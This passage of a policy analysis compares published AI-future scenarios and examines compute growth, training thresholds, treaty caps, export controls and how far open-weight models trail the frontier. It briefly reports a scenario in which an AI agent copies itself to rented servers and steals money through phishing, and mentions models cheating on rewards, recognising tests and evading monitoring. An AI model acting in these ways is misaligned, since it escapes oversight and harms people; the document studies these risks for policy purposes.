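CFG published its scenarios in July 2025 and arranged them by whether AI speeds up its own development and by whether one dominant developer or several competitors control the frontier. The five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

Each scenario also opens with a section on its main assumptions. Plateau, for example, assumes that extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns once developers have used up the best data. It also assumes that AI agents struggle with long tasks, that firms take years to adopt AI and that private funding dries up.

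In Plateau, developers build less because larger models have disappointed them. In GO-Science's Open Frontier, a conflict leaves them short of chips. Compute grows more slowly in both, but export controls would probably matter more in Open Frontier, where chips are scarce and still valuable. A scenario set can therefore vary compute and still leave out the cause that matters for a particular policy.

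The Diplomacy scenario is about whether governments can act together. An AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through phishing and theft, before its developer and the US military shut it down. Within weeks, AI safety becomes a top diplomatic priority. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public, but both let the companies keep developing them in private.

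In one ending, governments sign a treaty in 2031 that licenses advanced AI and taxes it at 25 per cent. In the other, the American President allows a "controlled pilot" of a powerful research system that year, China does the same within days, and competition replaces restraint.

The two endings differ in technology as well as state capacity. In the successful ending, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI models in October 2029, before the treaty. In the other, new models stop reasoning in language that people can read, and alignment research falls behind. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the same governments would have kept their agreement without the breakthrough.

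In Big AI, a rule's effect on competition depends heavily on its reach. In both endings, Washington restricts open-weight models that take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. In one, Europe responds by requiring publicly funded models to be open, and a European company becomes a serious competitor. In the other, the American order is also meant to bind cloud providers abroad, and Europe ends up dependent on American companies that suspend their services there.

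Adoption varies between CFG's stories, but CFG did not make it one of its nine core factors. It considered "quick AI uptake", meaning more than a billion weekly users, but concluded that this depended mostly on capability, competition and the state of alignment. The threshold was also low, since ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, according to GO-Science. A better measure would have been how much responsibility organisations give to AI, which can stay small even when almost everyone uses a chatbot.

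### Four responses to the same danger

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four scenarios and rate the risks of each. The scenarios differ in what governments do, but all assume the researchers' own view of the technology. The paper came out in May 2025, six months before the draft treaty that Scher also worked on.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
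|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project: Washington races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: private companies continue with little intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage: rival powers deter each other by threatening to disrupt AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

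"Harmful lock-in" means a bad state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

Threat of Sabotage requires developers to protect their models well enough to keep them from terrorists, but not so well that rival governments can't see or disrupt their work. Governments also have to notice a dangerous project and stop it before it produces a decisive advantage. This is easier while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that it might not always take that many.

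They doubt that Light-Touch can last, because they expect governments to become more involved as AI becomes important to national security.

The ratings depend on assumptions that apply to all four scenarios. In an appendix, Barnett and Scher list the main ones readers might disagree with. They assume that alignment is difficult, that AI could go from human level to superhuman in less than a decade, that defences will often fail against threats such as biological weapons, and that the US and Chinese governments will both come to take advanced AI seriously.

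If alignment were easy, the risk of losing control in a national project would fall sharply, but the risks of war and dictatorship might not. Barnett and Scher accept that their predictions and plans would change if their assumptions were substantially wrong.

Their advice to build an off switch depends less on their assumptions than their advice to use it does, because governments that could monitor and stop dangerous AI projects would be better prepared for terrorism and the spread of dangerous models even if misalignment proved manageable. But both recommendations require capable governments. The appendix assumes that a long international halt is politically and technically feasible, although the main text says there is not yet enough political will for one.

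### Eight worlds for American strategy

*Foreign Affairs*, an American magazine on international relations, published an essay that offers a simpler way to expose assumptions. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a republication of it. The essay asks three questions with two answers each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, possible worlds:

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or reach limits for a long period?
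- Will rivals find it easy or hard to copy a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or waiting to imitate others?

The answers lead to different advice. If superintelligence is possible, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing, the United States might consider a new Manhattan Project and the tightest export controls it can enforce. If China is not racing, the United States probably needs no emergency mobilisation and could slow down on its own to let safety work catch up.

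If China is racing but copying is easy, a single national champion provides little security because others will soon have whatever it builds. Resilience then matters more than containment. An agreement between the United States and China also becomes somewhat more likely, since both have reason to fear that terrorists or rogue states will get the technology.

The value of export controls in that world depends on why copying is easy. If China has developed a good alternative to American chips, they achieve almost nothing. If China copies through theft, or by training its models on the outputs of American ones, the controls can still slow it down. Two worlds with the same answers to all three questions can therefore need different policies.

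According to the essay, the questions also affect one another. Export controls can make copying harder, and China's decision to race may depend on how fast it thinks AI is advancing. Some of the eight worlds may therefore be short-lived. For instance, if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would probably start racing at once.

In every scenario, AI power still depends on compute and the energy to run it. The framework includes only two leading countries and would need to change if others reached the frontier. In the framework, the US government does not own the leading developers and cannot direct investment as the Chinese government can, so it has to rely on incentives, government contracts and trade rules.

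### What rival camps take for granted

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a survey of expert opinion by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, helps explain why different sets of scenarios fix different things. It sorts experts into three groups. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence and die out or permanently lose its power. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over many human tasks but leave countries and economies recognisable.

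The first two groups share most of their premises but disagree about what governments should do. Both expect AI to automate AI research and progress to accelerate dramatically. They differ mainly on whether people will learn to control the resulting AI in time, which is why one group proposes a national project to win the race and the other proposes a halt to end it.

Most, but not all, supporters of the replacement doctrine expect slower progress. Amadori and colleagues place essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic under this doctrine, although both men predict dramatic advances within a few years. Amadori and colleagues also admit that many experts hedge between doctrines.

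The doctrines can influence events as well as describe them. A government that believes in dominance might take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI programme. If the rival expects only ordinary economic change, it would see those measures as unprovoked aggression. Barnett and Scher leave little room for this mismatch because they assume that both Washington and Beijing will recognise the stakes.

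The scenario writers also consult many of the same people. Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI 2027 were among CFG's 20 experts, and CFG used AI 2027's compute projections as a benchmark for its own upper limits. Two others, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, advised both CFG and GO-Science. Agreement between these sets is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

### The four assumptions compared

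The table compares the sets with the main works from the three preceding sections, using the four grades of openness: varied, stated, stated in a supplement and silent. "Stated" includes assumptions that the main text openly rejects. An assumption counts as silent here if neither the scenario framework nor any accompanying list of assumptions gives it a value.

| Work | Compute keeps growing | A few developers lead | Governments can do what is needed | AI spreads at a certain speed |
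|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Stated in a supplement | Stated | Stated in a supplement | Stated |
| AI as Normal Technology | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| AI 2040 | Stated | Stated | Stated in a supplement | Stated |
| GO-Science | Varied | Varied | Stated | Varied |
| CFG | Varied | Varied | Varied | Varied |
| Barnett and Scher | Stated | Varied | Stated in a supplement | Silent |
| Kritik Bakış (*Foreign Affairs* essay) | Stated | Varied | Stated | Silent |

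Some of these marks are matters of judgement. AI as Normal Technology counts as "stated" for compute because Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold at any pace of technical progress. AI 2040 and Barnett and Scher's scenarios vary what governments choose to do, but a government that declines to act is different from one that tries and fails. CFG shows governments trying and failing when American and Chinese restraint breaks down.

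The speed of adoption is the assumption most often left unstated, though only two of the seven works omit it. Both are about rivalry between great powers. The *Foreign Affairs* essay discusses spreading American systems abroad at length, but none of its three questions is about how quickly organisations learn to use them. Barnett and Scher expect competition to push people into giving AI more independence, but don't say how fast.

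The omission matters most for a national project. Barnett and Scher say one of the project's main difficulties is turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries. Doing so depends partly on how quickly armed forces and weapons factories can start using new systems. If the United States were one year ahead but its military needed five years to adopt what the project produced, China would have time to catch up before the lead gave the United States much military advantage. The case for racing would then be considerably weaker, even if compute kept growing and only a few developers stayed at the frontier.

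## Does computing power keep growing?

All seven works compared above take a position on compute, but only GO-Science and CFG vary it. There is good evidence that developers keep getting more machines, but progress no longer closely follows that supply. In 2026 OpenAI's underlying models began to improve several times faster, while sales of AI chips grew at about the same rate as before. That matters for compute thresholds, treaty caps and export controls, which restrict hardware to restrict what AI can do.

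### Chips multiplied by algorithms

A developer can increase its effective compute by performing more operations or by getting more out of each one. The two gains multiply:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose that each year physical compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year. A milestone three years away at that pace requires 13.5<sup>3</sup>, or about 2,460, times today's effective compute. If effective compute instead grows by a factor of g each year, reaching the milestone takes 3 × ln 13.5 ÷ ln g years.

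| Yearly growth in physical compute | Yearly gain in algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait for the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 3 times | 13.5 times | 3 years |
| 2 times | 3 times | 6 times | 4.4 years |
| 2 times | 2 times | 4 times | 5.6 years |
| 2 times | 10 times | 20 times | 2.6 years |

In the last row, the milestone arrives early even though compute growth has fallen by more than half, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the chip shortage would still get the date wrong.

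Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, publishes the most widely used growth rates. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year.

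The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is close to Dean's projection for AI 2027, in which the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year.

Training compute can outgrow chip sales for a while, partly because developers train for longer. Training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If training time stopped growing, compute growth would fall from five times a year to about 3.6, unless developers added chips faster.

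The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI notes that they still use only part of the total, so they can continue for now. A company that began with a tenth of the world's AI compute, and quadrupled its holdings each year while the total grew 2.5 times, would own all of it in about five years. Well before then, its growth would have to slow towards the total's. If training compute grew only 2.5 times a year, a milestone three years away at the present pace would be about four years away.

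### Do better algorithms need more chips?

The table treats chips and algorithms as independent, but researchers disagree about whether they are. If better algorithms depend on growing compute, a chip shortage would slow both, as in the third row. If AI can improve algorithms on a fixed set of chips, the case in the fourth row is possible.

AI research depends on computing power partly because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by compute. If AI then supplied 100 times as much labour while the number of chips stayed the same, research would go ten times faster. If every advance needed a large experiment and the chips were already busy, the extra labour would add almost nothing. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed something in between, that coding 100 times faster would make research five times faster.

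Another reason is that some algorithms help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations might make it four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. A company that found the technique and then built much larger models would credit its researchers with a fourfold gain, although much of it came from the extra chips.

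Forecasts of runaway progress depend on a ratio that modellers call r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement in AI researchers is more than enough to produce the next, and progress accelerates even on fixed hardware. If r is below 1, progress tapers off because of diminishing returns. Counting the benefit of extra chips as algorithmic progress makes r look too high.

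Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. In his example, a company uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train its 2025 model and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train a better one in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the new model, so the apparent gain is about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a small model with the 2026 algorithms and 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the 2025 algorithms needed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match that small model, the true gain would be 2.5 times.

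The figures are invented, so they illustrate how to measure the effect but not how large it is. The correction also does not reduce the need for experiments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of an essay he published in December. A long halt in chip supply would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress too, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

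### What could stop the growth

Electricity is one possible limit. If each year's new chips provide 2.5 times as much computing power as the previous year's and do 1.4 times as much work per watt, they need about 1.8 times as much electricity. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and people who live nearby can object.

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures that would restrict data centres, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

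These votes make construction slower and less predictable, but they do not yet amount to a national limit, because a developer that loses in one town can try another state or country. They also suggest that a politician who wanted to restrict data centres could find support from people whose objections have nothing to do with superintelligence.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a blockade or invasion of Taiwan could cut the supply of these chips far more abruptly than a shortage of wafers or memory.

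Money may limit the growth of computing power before chip supply does. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Two more years of quadrupling would take Anthropic to about $640 billion a year. The whole industry's capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks faster growth in that total would require dramatic economic changes.

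Investors have so far been willing to pay for computing power. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That would cover two years of compute at the present rate of spending, but only about one year if spending kept quadrupling. This calculation leaves out the company's revenue.

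The share price has been less steady. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily record of AI news, reports that the shares fell below the offer price within days. By 4 December they were about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Neither movement is strong evidence about the next five years, but together they show how quickly the cost of raising money can change for a company that needs four times as much compute each year.

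Computing power will most likely keep growing over the next year or two, because companies have already raised the money and ordered many of the chips. In Wack's terms, this growth is close to predetermined. Fivefold growth each year through 2030 is a doubtful forecast, because the leading companies can't keep lengthening training runs or increasing their share of the world's chips enough to sustain it.

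### A story in which the chips stop

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, written in reply to AI 2027, reverses the assumption that computing power keeps growing. It keeps most of AI 2027's technical premises but changes the politics, which comes close to the test of reversing one assumption and following the story forward. Its author does not consider this future the most likely one and calls the title somewhat tongue-in-cheek.

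In one scenario, a trade war in 2025 causes a depression, many AI companies collapse, and OpenBrain only quadruples its compute. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan, and TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep China from capturing it. The United States and China both start building replacements, which will take more than four years. Until the replacements are finished, neither country can train a model much larger than its existing ones.

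AI keeps improving at first. In early 2027 the Chinese company DeepCent has a model somewhat better than its best human researcher, after a training run that took most of its servers for more than 90 days. The model makes research three times as fast. Its copies think so much alike that they are worth about ten very fast colleagues, rather than the thousands of extra researchers DeepCent had hoped for. By the end of the year progress is very slow, and campaigners hope to persuade the two governments to limit new chip factories before they open.

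AI progress stalls in this story because the invasion causes a chip shortage and algorithmic progress also levels off. The shortage alone would not be enough. DeepCent's researchers think they could still make their algorithms about 100 times as efficient before reaching theoretical limits. At a threefold gain each year, that would take 4.2 years, nearly as long as building the new factories, and models would keep improving throughout. A government that counted on a chip shortage to provide a pause would also need algorithmic progress to level off.

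The shortage also does not prevent harm from models that already exist. In this scenario, amateur hackers use AI coding tools to find weak points in almost any software more than a year old, and Chinese agents steal model weights from American companies. Better software security would be worth having in both this future and AI 2027's.

A reader's comment below the story describes a less violent way the same slowdown could happen. The commenter reasoned in 2025 that a single training system would cost about $100 billion by 2027, so compute would then grow only as fast as chips improved unless companies had reliable agents to sell. Anthropic's growth since then suggests that customers are paying for agents. But the argument still applies to the next increase in scale, which will need even more revenue.

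### OpenAI's loss record

Companies seldom reveal how much their underlying models improve, but OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026. Pretraining is the first and simplest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

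overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and an unreleased model from November had reached 0.732.

Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to the loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further fall in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before.

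There are less dramatic explanations than a sudden leap in AI research. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, on chips it already had. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also finds that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved over the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then leapt ahead. He reports the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

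Anthropic's own record, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives some support to the idea that OpenAI was catching up. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, a fall of about 0.02 a year. The best released model in November, Fable 5.2, had reached 0.237, which is roughly the same pace. The best unreleased model had reached 0.225, which is double that pace. The two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Slopes drawn between two points are also crude, but a doubling is still much less than a sevenfold change.

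Loss also misses a large part of progress. After pretraining, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and learns from the results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) cites three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose loss was almost identical at 0.902 to 0.904, but whose scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index were 127, 142.5 and 149. In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster, but capability indices showed no comparable break. As a possible explanation, METR hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

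Even on gw's reading, the record fits poorly with any scenario that ties progress to the world's supply of compute. Chip sales grew about 2.5 times a year both before and after February 2026, so extrapolating from them would have missed the change. The cause could be better algorithms, better data, AI's own contribution to research (which METR estimates separately), or a company starting to use its machines properly. A forecast of chip production includes none of these.

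Training runs have also been smaller than many people assumed. On 4 December Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In Dean's projection for AI 2027, Agent-2 takes about 200 times that number in January 2027. Yet AI's contribution to research is ahead of AI 2027's schedule, so the story's pace depended less on giant training runs than its supplement implied. This also makes GO-Science's Open Frontier look less well founded, because it pairs a chip shortage with the lowest capability score in the set.

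### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold works as long as dangerous models take more compute to train than harmless ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute a developer needs for the same result, but the legal thresholds don't fall with it.

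| Years from now | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |

A model exactly at California's threshold would fall below it with the first improvement in efficiency. If efficiency tripled each year, the same model would stay above the EU's threshold for about two years and one month. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, a rate Davidson mentions as an industry rumour, the model would reach the EU's threshold after one year.

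Anthropic's disclosure means California already has this problem. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one run, even if it didn't limit its pace of research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. By the arithmetic above, that would restore perhaps two years of coverage, or less if AI speeds up the search for better algorithms.

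Legislators could instead have the threshold fall automatically each year. After four years of threefold gains, it would be about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> and would cover many small companies and universities. Covering them might be justified if their models were as dangerous as today's frontier models, but an agency that could supervise five companies might not be able to supervise 500.

If algorithms stalled while compute grew quickly, the EU's law would instead burden more companies than necessary, but it would not miss the dangerous ones. A developer now using 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would reach the law's threshold after one year of fivefold growth, even though its model would still be well behind the best.

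Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This would account for better algorithms, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that a loss limit would leave out reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, would have reached such a limit before o3, although o3 was more capable.

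机器之心 explains his other objections. A company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how it ends a training run. A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most aware that it was being tested. OpenAI worries instead that stronger pretraining lets models reason without writing their thoughts down.

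Anthropic would combine loss with tests of the finished model, including whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. These are harder to write into law than one number. A simpler addition would be a threshold on a company's total spending on compute. Anthropic would exceed almost any such threshold, even if its training runs were small, because so much of its compute goes into experiments and reinforcement learning. A spending threshold could supplement the existing thresholds but not replace them, because it would miss a small company that copied frontier models cheaply.

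### Compute caps in a treaty

An error matters more with a cap, because a cap forbids a training run instead of attaching duties to it. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer could train a model equal to DeepSeek's R1 within MIRI's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations after about 15 months. After 4.2 years, the developer could train the equal of a model that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations without exceeding the cap.

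The treaty's ban on research into better algorithms is meant to prevent this. If the ban held yearly gains to 1.2 times, the wait for the 10<sup>26</sup> model would rise from 4.2 years to about 25. If secret research continued to improve algorithms tenfold each year, the wait would be two years. The case for a cap on compute therefore depends mainly on controlling research, which inspectors would find much harder to observe than a data centre.

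A treaty that lets companies share their algorithms can leave fewer chips unmonitored. On 5 December a forum user, backslashN (2026), pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that AI 2040's plan to publish algorithmic advances assumes inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. The plan traces companies' holdings down to about 2,800 H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 2,800 of them would need almost three years for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an equivalent run started two years later would take less than four months.

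Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, replied that Anthropic's disclosure covers most of its models but not necessarily the strongest. He guesses that the first version of Fable took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that better algorithms have since cut this to about 10<sup>26</sup>. If he is right, there would still be some time before small clusters became dangerous. But a treaty's designers would have to base the cap on what the latest algorithms can do, and revise it often.

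If a war or a financial crisis slowed the growth of computing power, governments would give up less by agreeing to a cap, and inspectors would have fewer new chips to trace. If growth continued, each year of delay in agreeing to a cap would leave inspectors with more chips to find.

### Export controls and smuggled chips

Small training runs weaken export controls less than they weaken training-compute thresholds, because export controls limit a country's total stock of chips. A Chinese developer that can train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations still needs chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. If the compute available to American companies grew 2.5 times a year and China's grew 1.5 times, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would increase 4.6 times in three years.

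The value of chip controls depends on their purpose. If algorithmic efficiency tripled annually, a country with a tenth of the frontier's training compute could match today's best model in about two years, as long as it could find or copy the algorithms. By then the leaders would have better models. Controls can therefore help preserve a lead, but they only delay a rival's acquisition of a particular dangerous capability, such as the ability to design weapons with AI.

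Export controls also have to keep the chips out of China. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Bloomberg reported in late November 2026 that at least two Chinese data centres had installed Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which the United States had not approved for export to China. The data centres had links to Megaspeed, which the US government has since blacklisted. The same week, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, after the US government tightened its rules to limit Chinese use of data centres abroad. Nvidia had already stopped selling to China.

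The discovery proves that restricted chips get through, including some of Nvidia's most powerful. Two data centres are too few to show what share gets through, and a control that stops most shipments can still slow a country down. The response also cut off buyers in four countries, whether or not they had dealt with China, which gives them a reason to look for another supplier.

Controls on chips would matter most if compute kept growing and remained the main source of progress. If algorithms became the main source, governments would need to pay more attention to the theft of research and model weights, because stealing these can save a rival more time than smuggling chips. If a war destroyed TSMC's factories, there would be few new chips to withhold, so who led would depend on how many chips already existed and where they were.

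### What would settle the question

The cheapest useful evidence would come from the experiment Davidson describes, in which companies train models with this year's algorithms and last year's amount of compute. If they published the results, outsiders could tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from more compute. The companies already have the models and scaling curves needed for comparison.

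Figures on how companies use their chips would help show how much AI research depends on compute for experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute and how much of their AI research is done by AI, and it gives a first set of figures for Anthropic. If research kept accelerating while the compute for experiments stayed flat, the case for runaway progress on fixed hardware would be much stronger. If the two always rose together, a chip shortage would seem more likely to slow progress.

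Outsiders also need reliable figures for training runs. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any run had used substantially more compute than GPT-4.5's, but said their uncertainty was extremely wide. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies and legislators argue about compute thresholds with few confirmed figures. Independent evaluators with access to a company's records could confirm its figures without making the details public.

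OpenAI's next models will test the explanations of its loss record fairly soon. At the rate METR measured after February, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 in November 2026 to 0.70 by early February 2027. At the earlier rate, it would not reach 0.70 until the spring of 2028. If gw is right that OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone. A deliberate pause would also slow the fall, and Anthropic has already postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Outsiders could distinguish the two causes only if companies said when they were holding back.

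## Do only a few developers lead?

The claim that a few developers lead combines three things that scenarios often treat as a single fact: the number of companies at the frontier, the time others need to catch up, and the ownership of the chips. In late 2026 about three companies had models close to the best, open-weight models trailed by three to ten months depending on the test, and five companies owned most of the world's AI compute. Each figure can change without the others and matters to different recommendations. If developers can reach the frontier with smaller training runs, more of them may get there, which would weaken any policy that relies on supervising a handful of companies.

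### How many companies are at the front

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169, and Google DeepMind's best scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The number of leading companies can change quickly. In early September, Google's newest model had scored only 157, which would have left two companies in front.

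Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Two days later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had scored 174. Epoch AI had found earlier in the year that a gap of eight points amounted to about four months, so Anthropic's five-point lead was equivalent to roughly two and a half months. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

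In his response to AI 2027, the blogger Peter McCluskey gave about a 20 per cent chance that the race would narrow to two projects, with all others at least three months behind. He expected three to six projects to be close enough to winning to matter. The October scores support his view, since third place was only about six weeks behind.

McCluskey was also unsure that a project three months behind would stop mattering. AI companies do not behave as if the runner-up loses everything. They seem to think first place is worth trillions of dollars, but they also seem to expect staff at the second and third companies to become extremely rich. McCluskey added that a scenario with only two projects has fewer chances for an alarming incident that makes everyone more careful. With more leading projects, there might be more of these warnings, but it might also be harder for the projects to agree on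 a response.

### How far behind the others are

Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

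Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so estimates made a month apart can differ by a month even if neither side has changed its pace.

The choice of test matters as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), both measure hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

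| Source | What it measures | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

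Questions from public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Either would make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, which may explain why the lag on private benchmarks is about twice as long as on public ones. An official who wants to know when criminals will have a certain ability should look for a private test of that ability, because a general ranking may give too early a date.

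The trend is also unclear. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, shows a general gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla's figures show the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but few trends in AI have been steady enough to justify that extrapolation.

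All these estimates start from the day a closed model reached the public. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader used every model internally for four months before release, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3, a rival three months behind the public frontier would be seven months behind the leader's internal one.

### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

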